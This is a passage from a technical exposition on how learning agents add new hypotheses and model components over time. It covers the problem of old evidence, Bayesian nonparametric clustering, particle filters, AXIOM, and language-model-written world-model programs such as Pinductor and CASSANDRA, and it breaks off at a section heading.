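The agent also has to decide whether the data it has already seen should count for or against a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is $10^{-10}$ for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the odds are more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so improbable on either hypothesis that she thinks of a third. Perhaps the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

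It seems obvious that the five results support this idea. Standard Bayesian theory has trouble explaining why, a difficulty that Clark Glymour identified in 1980. The inspector already knows the results, so their probability is 1. If the new hypothesis T implies them, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T\mid E) = \frac{P(T)\,P(E\mid T)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(T)\times 1}{1} = P(T)$$

and the evidence makes no difference. The online entry *Problem of old evidence* gives the best-known case from science. General relativity explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that was already well known, and most people regard this as a point in its favour.

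Some philosophers answer that scientists in such cases do learn a new fact, which is that the theory implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that this answer assumes the agent already had the theory among its propositions. They propose going back to the start instead. The inspector asks what prior she would have given to contaminated strips, takes that amount from the catch-all, and updates on the five results as if the hypothesis had been there all along. If all three priors are equal, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If she instead gives contaminated strips a prior of 0.04 and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, they are still about 260 times as probable.

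This works well for the inspector, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an agent following it as a general policy can keep making bad forecasts forever, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. The cause is *overfitting*, in which a hypothesis matches the past data because someone designed it to.

The argument uses a fair coin. Suppose "fair" is already on the list, the catch-all has a prior of 0.1, and each new hypothesis takes half of what the catch-all has left. The tenth new hypothesis gets a prior of about 0.0001. It gives a probability of 1 to the exact sequence of tosses so far, then makes a lopsided forecast for the next one. If there have been 20 tosses since the ninth new hypothesis arrived, and every earlier hypothesis gave each of those tosses a probability of 1/2, the perfect fit multiplies the tenth's odds by about a million. Its odds against all its rivals combined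 are then at least 100 to 1, and the agent adopts its forecast. The next few tosses may discredit it, but an eleventh can do the same after another wait, and this can repeat forever. Shrinking the priors does not help, because the evidence from a perfect fit grows faster than the priors shrink.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to stop old data from counting for or against a new hypothesis. When a hypothesis arrives, the agent treats it as if it had given the past data the same probability that the agent did. Its posterior therefore starts equal to its prior, and only later observations can raise or lower it. They prove that if the true hypothesis is ever on the list, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds even if other hypotheses keep arriving forever, provided that their priors all come out of a fixed reserve.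 The theorem takes as given the procedure that generates hypotheses and sets their priors, although the procedure can respond to the data. They conjecture that forecasts of the more distant future also converge.

This policy also suits an agent that has discarded its data, because the agent needs only the new hypothesis's weight and whatever it takes to compute that hypothesis's next forecast.

Ignoring the observations that suggested a hypothesis delays the conclusion. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a probability of 0.04 and ignores her first five tests, she starts with odds of 24 to 1 against them. Each further positive test multiplies the odds by five, so another five bring them to about 130 to 1 in favour. For a person with one simple idea, ignoring the first five results seems too cautious. The caution makes more sense for a program that generates thousands of candidates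 by studying the record, because some of them will fit that record by luck. Such a program could reasonably count any old observations it has kept that played no part in producing a candidate.

### Where the prior comes from

None of these rules explains why $H_3$ should get 0.04 rather than 0.01. Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, propose an agent that never has to write such a number down. Instead of an explicit universal mixture like Solomonoff's, the agent has a process that generates theories, some more often than others. This process implicitly represents the agent's beliefs about all possible hypotheses, and the agent acts on a limited set of explicit theories sampled from it.

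In the simplest case, the agent could give every sampled theory the same starting weight. A theory that deserves a high prior would turn up more often, and that frequency would give it more weight. If the process already favours simple theories, adding a bonus for simplicity would count simplicity twice. Evidence could be counted twice in the same way if the process examines past data before it proposes a theory, as the language models in the two model-discovery systems do, because its output already reflects those data.

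This moves the problem from choosing priors to choosing a process for producing hypotheses, and Sunehag and Hutter themselves ask what an ideal sampling process would be like. The change still helps, because a process can be small enough for a bounded agent to store even when the list of hypotheses it can produce is too long to store.

### What a late hypothesis costs

The exact prior matters little for forecasting. If a newcomer joins with weight w, the earlier loss bound for mixtures applies from then on, so the agent's total log loss after that point exceeds the newcomer's by at most ln(1/w). With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat, about 1.44 bits. $H_3$ joined with a weight of 0.04, and ln(1/0.04) is 3.2, so however long the agent runs, it will lose at most 3.2 nats more than if it had switched entirely to $H_3$ when it first thought of it. If $H_3$ forecasts better than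 the old hypotheses by 0.1 nats per observation, the agent makes up this loss in about 32 observations. Halving the weight to 0.02 would add only 0.7 nats to the bound.

Admitting a useless hypothesis does even less harm. The explicit hypotheses had a total weight of 0.9 before $H_3$ was added and 0.94 afterwards. An agent that admits $H_3$ can therefore lose at most ln(0.94/0.9), or about 0.04 nats, over all future predictions compared with one that rejects it. As long as each new hypothesis gets a small weight, an agent that cares only about accuracy has little reason to demand strong evidence before admitting it.

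The bound requires some forecast from the catch-all, which still has a weight of 0.06. In *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, Mourtada and Maillard (2017) use a method from online learning that they call the abstention trick and credit to Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk. It treats every hypothesis that has not yet arrived as making the same forecast as the agent. The agent avoids circularity by averaging the forecasts of the hypotheses it does have and assigning the result to the absent ones. Under log loss, the catch-all's weight then changes only when a new hypothesis takes some of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide took their rule about past data from this trick.

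The agent can set the catch-all's likelihood equal to the probability it gave to the observation. This is a convention, not an estimate of how well unknown theories would have predicted the observation. Under this convention, the catch-all never gains probability when the explicit hypotheses fail, so the agent still needs predictive checks or a broad rival hypothesis to detect that something is wrong.

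Earman worried that successive theories would have to share an ever smaller remainder of the catch-all, until a new one had hardly any chance. Mourtada and Maillard avoid this by allowing weights that do not add up to one. The agent can choose each weight $\pi_i$ when hypothesis i arrives, without knowing how many others will follow. If $M_T$ hypotheses have arrived by time T, the agent's extra loss compared with hypothesis i, from its arrival onwards, is at most

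$$\ln\frac{\pi_1 + \pi_2 + \cdots + \pi_{M_T}}{\pi_i}$$

With $H_3$ on the list, the weights add up to 0.94. If the agent adds ten more hypotheses at 0.04 each, the total reaches 1.34 and the bound for $H_3$ rises from 3.2 to 3.5 nats. Adding hypotheses therefore weakens the guarantee for earlier ones, but only slowly.

Suppose one new hypothesis arrives at every step for a million steps. If they all have equal weights, the agent's extra loss compared with any of them is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the hypothesis that arrives at step τ has weight 1/τ, the bound after T steps becomes ln τ + ln(1 + ln T). For a hypothesis that arrived at step 1,000, this is 9.6 nats after a million steps and 10.0 after a billion. The second scheme favours early arrivals, which makes sense if the agent thinks of the more plausible hypotheses first.

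These extra losses are far smaller than the regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the earlier results on expert advice. In those results the agent had to follow one expert at a time under a general bounded loss, whereas here it can average the forecasts, and averaging helps under log loss.

The best hypothesis may also change over time. To handle this, a second algorithm by Mourtada and Maillard takes a fraction 1/t of the total weight at step t and redistributes it among all the hypotheses present, so that no hypothesis's weight becomes too small to recover. If one new hypothesis arrives per step, then over a million steps the agent loses at most about 69 nats more than someone who follows the best hypothesis, switches to a better newcomer at the ideal moment, and later switches back to an old hypothesis. A third algorithm covers the case in which the best forecaster keeps alternating among a few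 good hypotheses out of many.

Mourtada and Maillard give a practical reason to start with a short list of hypotheses even when the agent could write a longer one. Complex models take longer to fit and help little at first, so the agent can save computation by adding them only when it has enough data for them to be useful. But neither their theorems nor the two philosophical accounts determine when the agent should look for a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat that decision as external to their theory, and Sterkenburg and de Heide leave it for later work. Admitting a hypothesis does little harm, which suggests that the decision is mostly about computation. Searching for candidates and running them takes time, so a failed predictive check is most useful as a signal to give the search more time.

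The algorithms also need memory and computation in proportion to the number of hypotheses they hold, and they never drop any. An agent with a fixed memory has to remove old hypotheses to make room for new ones, and the bounds don't cover the case where a removed hypothesis would have become the best. Peng and Zhang's pool drops models and still has a guarantee, but all its models come from a list that is complete from the start.

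## How can a model add parts to itself as data arrive?

A catch-all hypothesis gives the next observation no definite probability, because nobody knows what a hypothesis not yet conceived would predict. This is less of a problem if the agent knows what form any addition will take. Suppose a machine has several operating modes, each with its own typical temperature, and the agent must infer the number of modes from thermometer readings. A reading far from all the known modes probably comes from a new one. The agent can calculate how probable the reading would be under a new mode by averaging over the typical temperatures that mode might have.

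Statisticians call models of this kind *Bayesian nonparametric*. Despite the name, they do have parameters, and the number of parameters can grow with the data.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The best-known prior for such models imagines customers entering a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty one with a probability proportional to a constant α. The customers are observations and the tables are clusters. After n observations, of which $n_k$ are in cluster k,

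$$P(\text{join cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{start a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the tenth observation starts a new cluster with probability 0.1. The probability falls with each new observation but never reaches zero, so the expected number of clusters rises slowly, to about 7.5 after 1,000 observations and 14.4 after a million.

The probability of a grouping doesn't depend on the order of the observations, even though the process seems to favour earlier ones. For example, with three observations and α = 1, the probability that the first two share a cluster and the third is alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that the first and third share a cluster and the second is alone is also 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

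To assign a reading to a mode, the agent multiplies each mode's prior by the likelihood of the reading under that mode. Suppose it has seen nine readings, six from mode A with an average of 20 degrees and three from mode B with an average of 26. Readings within a mode have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and before seeing any data the agent expected a mode's typical temperature to be 20, give or take 5. The tenth reading is 23.

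| Option | Prior | Density of the reading | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 0.6 | 0.0078 | 0.0047 | 0.30 |
| Mode B | 0.3 | 0.0140 | 0.0042 | 0.27 |
| A new mode | 0.1 | 0.0658 | 0.0066 | 0.43 |

A new mode is the most probable explanation, although it had the lowest prior. If the agent accepts this explanation, it starts a third pair of totals, with a count of 1 and a sum of 23.

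But accepting the new mode would be wrong more often than not. An exact Bayesian would keep all three possibilities open and do the same for every later reading. There are 115,975 ways to group ten readings and more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty, so a bounded agent needs an approximation.

### Particle filters and variational updates

A *particle filter*, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, stores a fixed number of complete guesses called particles. In this case each particle is one way of grouping the past readings, and it consists only of the totals for its clusters. When a reading arrives, the filter takes three steps:

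1. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that the particle gave to the reading.
2. It assigns the reading to a cluster within each particle, at random, using posterior probabilities like those in the table.
3. It resamples, which means that it copies particles with high weights and drops some with low ones.

With 100 particles, about 43 would assign the reading of 23 to a new mode, 30 to A and 27 to B. If the next reading is also 23, its density is 0.040 under the particles that already have a third mode, and 0.023 or 0.029 under the others. After resampling, about 53 particles would have the earlier 23 assigned to a new mode.

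The filter discards the readings and every guess that has no copies left. Random copying eliminates guesses even when all of them predict equally well. If the filter resamples 100 equally good particles after every reading, then after about 200 readings, on average, they all descend from one of the original particles. From then on, every particle contains the same guess about the tenth reading, whether or not that guess is right.

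*Variational* methods instead keep one approximate posterior Q of a simple form and adjust it to reduce a quantity called the variational free energy:

$$F(Q) = D\big(Q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid \text{data})\big) - \log P(\text{data})$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so F is at least the negative log marginal likelihood. Lowering F brings Q closer to the true posterior. In the usual version, Q treats the cluster assignments and the cluster means as independent, and the program splits each reading among the clusters. With the fractions in the table, mode A would receive 0.30 of the reading of 23, which would change its count to 6.30 and its average to 20.14.

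This takes less memory than 100 particles, but it discards the connection between the assignment and the mean. If the reading belongs to A, A's average is 20.43, and if it doesn't, the average is 20. The agent stores a single average between the two. When later readings show there was a third mode, the agent cannot remove the 0.30 of a reading it added to A unless it kept a record of that addition.

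Early errors therefore persist under both methods, but wrongly separated clusters are easier to repair than wrongly combined ones. The agent can merge two clusters by adding their counts and sums. For example, merging mode A (count 6, sum 120) with a stray cluster (count 1, sum 23) gives a count of 7 and a sum of 143, as if the agent had never separated them. But if the agent has wrongly combined two clusters, the totals don't show how to split them. A count of 2 and a sum of 46 could come from two readings of 23, or from one of 20 and one of 26. So an agent that deletes its data should add clusters readily and merge them later.

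### Simplifying without the data

*Bayesian model reduction* extends this advantage beyond clusters. Suppose an agent has computed the posterior for a model η under a broad prior, and then considers a narrower prior that removes some of the model's flexibility. Da Costa and colleagues give a formula for comparing the two:

$$\frac{P_{\text{narrow}}(\text{data})}{P_{\text{broad}}(\text{data})} = E_{P_{\text{broad}}(\eta\mid\text{data})}\left[\frac{P_{\text{narrow}}(\eta)}{P_{\text{broad}}(\eta)}\right]$$

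The agent can compute the right-hand side from the two priors and the posterior it already holds, without the data. For example, suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and then sees ten heads and ten tails. At a bias of 1/2, its prior density was 1 and its posterior density is 3.7. The marginal likelihood of the fair-coin model is therefore 3.7 times that of the model with unknown bias, so the learner can drop the bias parameter.

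The formula works only if the narrow prior excludes everything the broad prior excludes, so an agent can use it to remove parts but not to add them. Da Costa and colleagues also warn that choosing a prior by its marginal likelihood can overfit, so the agent should wait until it has enough data.

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to find the right complexity for a model. An agent can start with a large model and prune it, which the paper compares to the usual practice with neural networks, or start with almost nothing and add parts as needed. Pruning suits a general-purpose system that has to specialise, while growing produces a specialist from the start. Growing is also the more natural choice for an agent with little memory, which may not have room for the large model.

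### AXIOM

*Active inference* treats perception, learning and action as ways of maximising the marginal likelihood of an agent's model. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an active-inference program of the same name that learns simple video games from their pixels by adding and merging model components. Its world model consists of four mixtures, each with a limit on its number of components.

| Mixture | What one component represents | Limit |
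|---|---|---|
| Slot | An object on the screen, with its position, colour and size | 32 |
| Identity | A type of object, defined by colour and shape | 32 |
| Transition | A kind of motion, such as free flight | 500 |
| Recurrent | A situation: where an object is, what is near it, the player's action, and the motion and reward that follow | 5,000 |

The program learns from each frame once and does not store it. For an observation y, it calculates how well each existing component fits and compares the best score with a threshold. It keeps the best component if

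$$E_q[\log p(y\mid\Theta_c)] \ge \log p_0(y) + \log\alpha$$

where $\Theta_c$ stands for the component's parameters, q is the program's current beliefs about them, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability of y under an empty component. Otherwise it adds a component, provided that it has not reached the limit. *AXIOM* calls this a deterministic version of the Chinese restaurant process, though the stated rule leaves out the number of observations in each cluster. For the machine's reading of 23, the best existing score is −5.35, for mode B, and the threshold with α = 1 is −2.72, so the rule would add a mode. It would do so with certainty, even though the posterior probability of a new mode was only 0.43.

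The program therefore resembles a particle filter with a single particle, and some of its mistakes are permanent. It never revises a motion in the transition mixture after adding it. For the other parameters, it blends the old values with values estimated from the current frame. If it gave the current frame a constant weight of 1%, a frame's influence would halve about every 69 frames.

Every 500 frames, the program looks for similar components in the recurrent mixture and tries to merge them. To test a merge, it simulates data from its own model and calculates a bound on the marginal likelihood of the rewards and motions in those data. It keeps the merge if the bound is at least as high for the simpler model. Simulated data tend to favour the model that produced them, as happened with the purely semantic learner, but that bias is less harmful here because it protects existing components.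 A merge can also turn a few experiences into a general rule. For example, the program may store a separate situation with a penalty each time the ball hits the bottom of the screen. Once it merges these situations, it expects a penalty anywhere along the bottom edge.

The program chooses its actions by simulating up to 512 sequences of 32 actions and favouring those with high predicted rewards or a large expected gain in information.

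The test used ten games designed for it and allowed 10,000 interactions with each. The comparison programs were BBF, which learns the value of actions without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with a neural network. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs. The last column shows AXIOM's score when it never merges components.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
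|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three programs in six games and tied for the highest in two. *AXIOM* describes its results as at least as good as both rivals' in every game, but the program's average was lower than both of theirs on Cross and Drive. Its lead on Impact is also uncertain, because scores varied widely between runs. The large margins on Gold and Hunt are more convincing. After 100,000 interactions, BBF scored about as well on Hunt as AXIOM had after 10,000, and neither rival had caught up on Gold.

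Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions and has to generalise from one place to another. It hurt performance in Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road. After a merge, the program treated moving up the screen as a single familiar situation, so colliding with cars had a higher expected information gain. A version that ignored information gain scored −7, the best result on Cross, but it did so by no longer trying to cross after a few collisions.

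AXIOM's model had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating it took about 18 milliseconds per step on one graphics processor, though planning took another 250 to 530 milliseconds. AXIOM fits a fixed budget better than most systems that change their own structure, because it has a fixed limit on its components and stores no frames.

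However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to AXIOM's rivals, because the games consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, which is the kind of world AXIOM's four mixtures assume. Its designers acknowledge that they built in these assumptions and that the program did not discover them. When they also set by hand the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting the program learn it, the average score on Drive rose from −49 to −22.

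Another experiment changed the colours of all the objects after 5,000 steps. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score often dropped before recovering. Telling AXIOM to ignore colour could prevent this, but only in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to identify the objects.

### Learning a discrete model from nothing

Friston and colleagues give their program less to start with. Its model uses hidden states that change from one moment to the next, but at first it has none. The program adds structure if and only if the causes it has already inferred cannot explain a new observation. It learns by counting how often each state occurs with each observation.

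It then reduces the model for a particular purpose, keeping the transitions that form closed paths through rewarded states and removing those that lead to penalties. To plan, it works backwards from the rewarded states and takes the shortest path to the nearest one. The technical note illustrates the procedure with a small arcade game.

This shows how structure can grow from data without a list of candidate models, but the growth rule seems best suited to worlds with little noise. If a camera's pixels flickered at random, a program that compared whole images exactly would find almost every image new. The reduction step also serves a narrower goal than accurate forecasting, because it can delete transitions that play no part in reaching the current reward. If the rewards change, a deleted transition may be essential, and the program would have to learn it again.

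### Is only the size of the model open?

In all these models, the designer chooses what a component is, and the data determine only how many there are. This can be a serious limitation, as the alternating coin shows. Suppose an agent models the tosses as coming from a growing collection of coins, each with its own bias, and a Chinese restaurant process determines which coin produced each toss. Any such mixture gives heads a fixed probability, so it behaves exactly like a single coin, and the agent's forecast stays near one half however many coins it adds. The agent could learn the pattern with two clusters if each cluster described a pair of successive tosses, but the designer would have to choose to use pairs.

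In *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (2023), Feras Saad and co-authors describe a program that searches for a model's form as well as its size. The models are *Gaussian processes*, which assign probabilities to whole curves by specifying how strongly the values at any two times are related. The program builds them from simple blocks that represent straight-line trends, smooth variation and repeating cycles. It can add blocks together, multiply them, or switch from one to another at a certain date. For sales that rise steadily and peak every December, it might find a straight-line trend plus a yearly cycle.

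Each particle is one such expression with values for its parameters. When new data arrive, the program reweights and resamples the particles as usual. It then proposes random changes to each expression, such as replacing a trend with a cycle, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the particles approximating the posterior. These changes let the program correct early mistakes, which an ordinary particle filter cannot do.

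The program needs all the past data for the correction, because it has to calculate how well the changed expression fits them. The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as many observations take a thousand times as long. The method updates its models as data arrive, but it needs more memory and more computation per step as the data accumulate. It also uses a list of building blocks that people chose.

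That last objection applies to every program, since each has to write its models in some language. Da Costa and colleagues also argue that built-in assumptions are normal in nature. Human infants seem to start with knowledge about objects, places, numbers and other agents, which came from evolution rather than a designer. A better test of a family of models is whether it is broad enough to cover the situations the agent will meet and small enough for the agent to search.

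### A general class that an agent could search

*Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) proposes a class of models meant to pass that test. An alternative is to search all programs up to some length. An earlier agent did this for simplified Atari games and learned about as efficiently as people, but it searched programs written in the same code grammar that had generated the games. In a more complex world there may be far too many such programs to search, and outside a game nobody has the grammar.

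Da Costa instead builds models by stacking two kinds of modules. The first has a discrete hidden state, such as which room the agent is in, and a table of probabilities for how the state changes after each action. The second handles continuous quantities with a set of linear rules and a switch that selects among them. On a pool table, one rule describes a ball rolling freely and others describe its bounces off the cushions. The ball's position determines which rule applies. The agent can change the number of levels, the number of separate variables at each level, and whether a variable has a velocity and an acceleration as well as a position.

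The search is easier because the choice of hidden variables largely determines the arrows between them. In an unrestricted causal network, arrows can connect ten variables in about $4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. Models from this class have reproduced video and sound and planned from pixels. But the argument for the class as a whole relies on its expressive power and includes no experiments on how well an agent could search it. Da Costa and colleagues expect the class to be insufficient for many purposes. For example, the switching rules do not yet cover random disturbances that persist over time, such as gusts of wind.

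Expressive models may also require a lot of memory and data from a bounded agent. A pendulum's acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle. To keep its error within 1% of the maximum acceleration over a full turn, a model made of straight segments of equal width needs about 16 of them, and to keep it within 0.01% it needs about 160. The agent has to store every segment and observe the pendulum in each one's range of angles. If the agent's modeling language included the sine function, it would have only one constant to learn.

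## Can new models be written as programs when they are needed?

No designer can foresee every function that an agent's models will need, but an agent that writes its models in a general programming language can define and reuse its own functions. A program that makes random choices is a complete probabilistic model. The hard part is finding a good program among the many possible ones, and several recent systems use language models to write candidate programs.

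### A small program for a large world

This program, written in a language called WebPPL, describes a tug-of-war league:

```
var model = function() {
  var strong = mem(function(athlete) { return flip(0.5) })
  var lazy = mem(function(athlete, match) { return flip(0.2) })
  var pull = function(athlete, match) {
    return (strong(athlete) ? 2 : 1) * (lazy(athlete, match) ? 0.5 : 1)
  }
  condition(pull('Kay', 1) > pull('Avery', 1))
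  return strong('Kay')
}
Infer({model: model, method: 'rejection'})
```

Half of all athletes are strong, and strong athletes pull twice as hard as weak ones. In any match, each athlete has a 20% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength. If both pull equally hard, the match is a tie. `mem` stores each random result, so an athlete who is strong in one match is strong in all of them. The `condition` line records an observation, here that Kay beat Avery in match 1.

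To estimate how likely Kay is to be strong, the computer can use *rejection sampling*. It runs the program many times, discards every run in which Kay doesn't win, and counts how often Kay is strong in the rest. Changing the `return` line gives answers to other questions.

| Question | Before the match | After Kay's win |
|---|---|---|
| Is Kay strong? | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Is Avery strong? | 0.50 | 0.14 |
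| Was Avery lazy in match 1? | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Will Kay win a rematch? | 0.29 | 0.65 |

A league of 1,000 athletes and 10,000 matches has 21,000 yes-or-no variables in this model, and therefore $2^{21{,}000}$ possible states. The program stays the same length because it defines strength once for all athletes. It also creates variables only when it uses them, so inferring Kay's strength from the first match requires four random choices and none for the rest of the league.

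These savings don't extend to what the agent learns with the model. Match results make its beliefs about different athletes depend on each other, so after 10,000 matches it has to store either the results or a complicated posterior. Computation can also grow quickly as results accumulate. Rejection sampling keeps 29% of runs when the agent conditions on one win, but only about four in a million when it conditions on wins in ten matches between different pairs.

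### Writing a model for one question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small model like this for each new situation. An ideal reasoner would answer a problem τ using all its background knowledge K. Their *Model Synthesis Architecture* uses only the relevant part, K′, and turns it into a program M:

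$$P(\text{answer}\mid\tau,K)\;\approx\;P(\text{answer}\mid\tau,K')\;\approx\;P(\text{answer}\mid M)$$

A language model does the first four steps. In one of their examples, Kay beats Avery but pulls a shoulder muscle in the process.

1. It translates each observation and question into a line of code. These lines can call functions that don't exist yet, such as one for whether Kay pulled a muscle in match 1.
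2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that such injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches.
3. It drafts a dependency graph, a list of the variables and what each depends on. Here, how hard an athlete pulls depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries.
4. It writes the program, which has to define all the functions from the first step. One program gave each athlete a 5% chance of injury per match and reduced an injured athlete's pull by 30%.
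5. Rejection sampling then answers the questions.

Adding the same injury to the small program above would take a line or two. Avery's chance of winning the rematch would rise from 4% to 35%, because every tie would become a loss for Kay.

Wong and colleagues choose among candidate models by a usefulness score, which could weigh the expected accuracy of a model's answers against the computation they require. In their experiments, the language model wrote one translation, eight versions of the background knowledge with their graphs, and one program, which only had to run and return answers. The same language model scored the eight versions.

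The system makes this choice without using posterior probability, so it could accept a program that makes the observed results very improbable, as long as rejection sampling still returned answers. The fraction of runs that rejection sampling keeps, 0.29 for the small program, estimates the marginal likelihood, which is most of what a Bayesian comparison needs. An agent that drafted several programs could use these fractions to weight them, as long as the observations meant the same thing in every program. A usefulness score would still help, because the most probable program may take too long to run.

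### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the method as an account of human thinking, so they compared its answers with people's rather than with the truth. Participants read about small tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon, then answered eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and the results of new matches. For each question, they marked five points on a scale to show how uncertain they were.

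| Experiment | What the description included | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The relevant variables and how they interact | 78 |
| 2 | Only the names of the main variables | 80 |
| 3 | The same as in experiment 2, plus an unexpected detail such as an energy drink | 20, and 20 others who supplied the details |

The main comparison was with the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, answering the questions itself, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The first two experiments also included programs the researchers had written by hand, but those programs could not handle the unexpected details in the third experiment.

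The synthesized programs generally matched people's average answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They matched people better than the language model did on its own, except in the biathlon, where the two were about equal. The gap was largest in experiment 3. The language model tended to change its answers too much after surprising results. For example, when a good athlete unexpectedly lost once, it sometimes reversed its ranking of who was better.

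This supports the idea that people reason with something like a small causal model, but it is weaker evidence that the method can invent models. The language model's prompt contained finished programs for the other two sports, and the programs it wrote often stayed too close to these examples. It had trouble with comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers supplied code for "before" and "after". Experiment 3 was also less open-ended than it sounds, because the researchers reduced 81 comments to nine, each a single sentence about one athlete. They did not test newer reasoning models, which they expect to be better at both answering the questions and writing the programs.

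The method does fit a fixed memory in one respect, since the language model takes up about 140 gigabytes (at two bytes per parameter) however many questions the agent asks. But the language model's background knowledge comes from offline training, and nothing the agent observes in one tournament improves the probabilistic model it writes for the next.

### Learning a program from experience

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldCoder, an earlier program that learns as it acts. In WorldCoder, a language model writes code that predicts the next state and the reward, and a planner uses the code to choose actions. WorldCoder stores every transition it observes, and revises the code if it contradicts a stored transition or if the planner can't find a way to reach the goal. The method assumes a deterministic world. PoE-World allows for chance by combining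 many small programs, but according to *CASSANDRA* it handles only limited kinds of probability distribution and hasn't been tested in complex random environments.

Many such systems also assume that the agent can see the full state of the world, at least afterwards. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. The paper's system, Pinductor, uses a language model to write four pieces of code, which describe the initial state, how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it receives. The designers supply a description of the task and the format of a state, but never the hidden states.

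To score a candidate, Pinductor runs it as a particle filter on the recorded actions. Each particle is a guess about the hidden state and predicts an observation ô. The weight of a particle depends on the distance d between this prediction and the real observation o:

$$\text{weight}\;\propto\;e^{-d(\hat o,\,o)/\kappa}$$

The constant κ determines how much a near miss counts. The candidate's score is the average log weight under the updated beliefs, summed over the recording. Pinductor then gives the language model the score, the worst failures and the situations in which earlier candidates disagree, and prompts it to revise the candidate.

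This score measures accuracy but leaves out the complexity term in the marginal likelihood. Suppose two candidates have 100 particles each. All of the first candidate's particles predict an observation exactly, but only one of the second's does, and the rest are far off. After the update, almost all of the second candidate's weight is on its one good particle, so the two scores are nearly equal, even though the first candidate's marginal likelihood is about 100 times as high. The score can therefore favour a candidate that makes many scattered guesses over one that predicts well.

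Pinductor started with ten demonstrations of each task and then played three episodes. On five grid-world tasks, it did about as well as POMDP Coder, a similar system that is given the hidden states during learning. It was also competitive with reinforcement-learning programs that played 1,000 episodes. Repeated revision was essential on a task that involves avoiding lava, where the full procedure succeeded in 83% of episodes, compared with 8% for a single request to the language model.

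The results on other tasks were mixed. In a block-stacking task, Pinductor succeeded in 60% of episodes and POMDP Coder in all of them. Part of the gap arose because the demonstrations did not settle what the gripper does at the end of the row. On the medium and hard versions of Minesweeper, every method did badly, including the correct model with Pinductor's filter and planner, so a better world model would not have helped.

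CASSANDRA, the system that Lymperopoulos and colleagues built, handles predictable and random variables separately. A language model writes code for the predictable ones. For the random ones, the system searches for a graph of dependencies E among the variables V that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\log P(D\mid E)\;-\;\lambda_1\frac{|E|}{|V|^2}\;+\;\lambda_2\log P_{\text{LM}}(\text{"yes"})$$

Here D is the data, |E| is the number of links, and the last term uses the language model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the graph is consistent with a description of the environment. This score is closer to Bayesian inference than the usefulness score is, because it combines a likelihood with a prior. But it uses the average log-likelihood per transition, so if λ₂ stays fixed, more data never reduce the prior's influence. Under Bayes' rule, the data eventually outweigh the prior, so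 an agent that kept learning would have to reduce λ₂ as its data grew.

In a simulated coffee shop, agents that planned with CASSANDRA finished 50 days with an average of 9,951 units of money. The average fell to 4,853 when the model predicted each random variable separately, and to 1,670 when the search for a graph used no language model. CASSANDRA's search also found a link that the description did not mention, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day. The different versions had nearly the same average prediction errors for single variables, but those errors don't measure whether a model predicts realistic combinations, such as high sales on days with many customers. Log loss on the whole observation would measure this.

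In a harder theme-park simulation, the agent avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95% of runs, compared with 29% when the model predicted the random variables separately. But CASSANDRA learns offline, and its designers decided which variables were random. An offline version of WorldCoder never learned the park's formula for ride excitement, in which each additional duplicate ride adds less. The formula wasn't in the documentation, and the language model couldn't infer it from one failed prediction at a time.

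### Libraries and the order of experience

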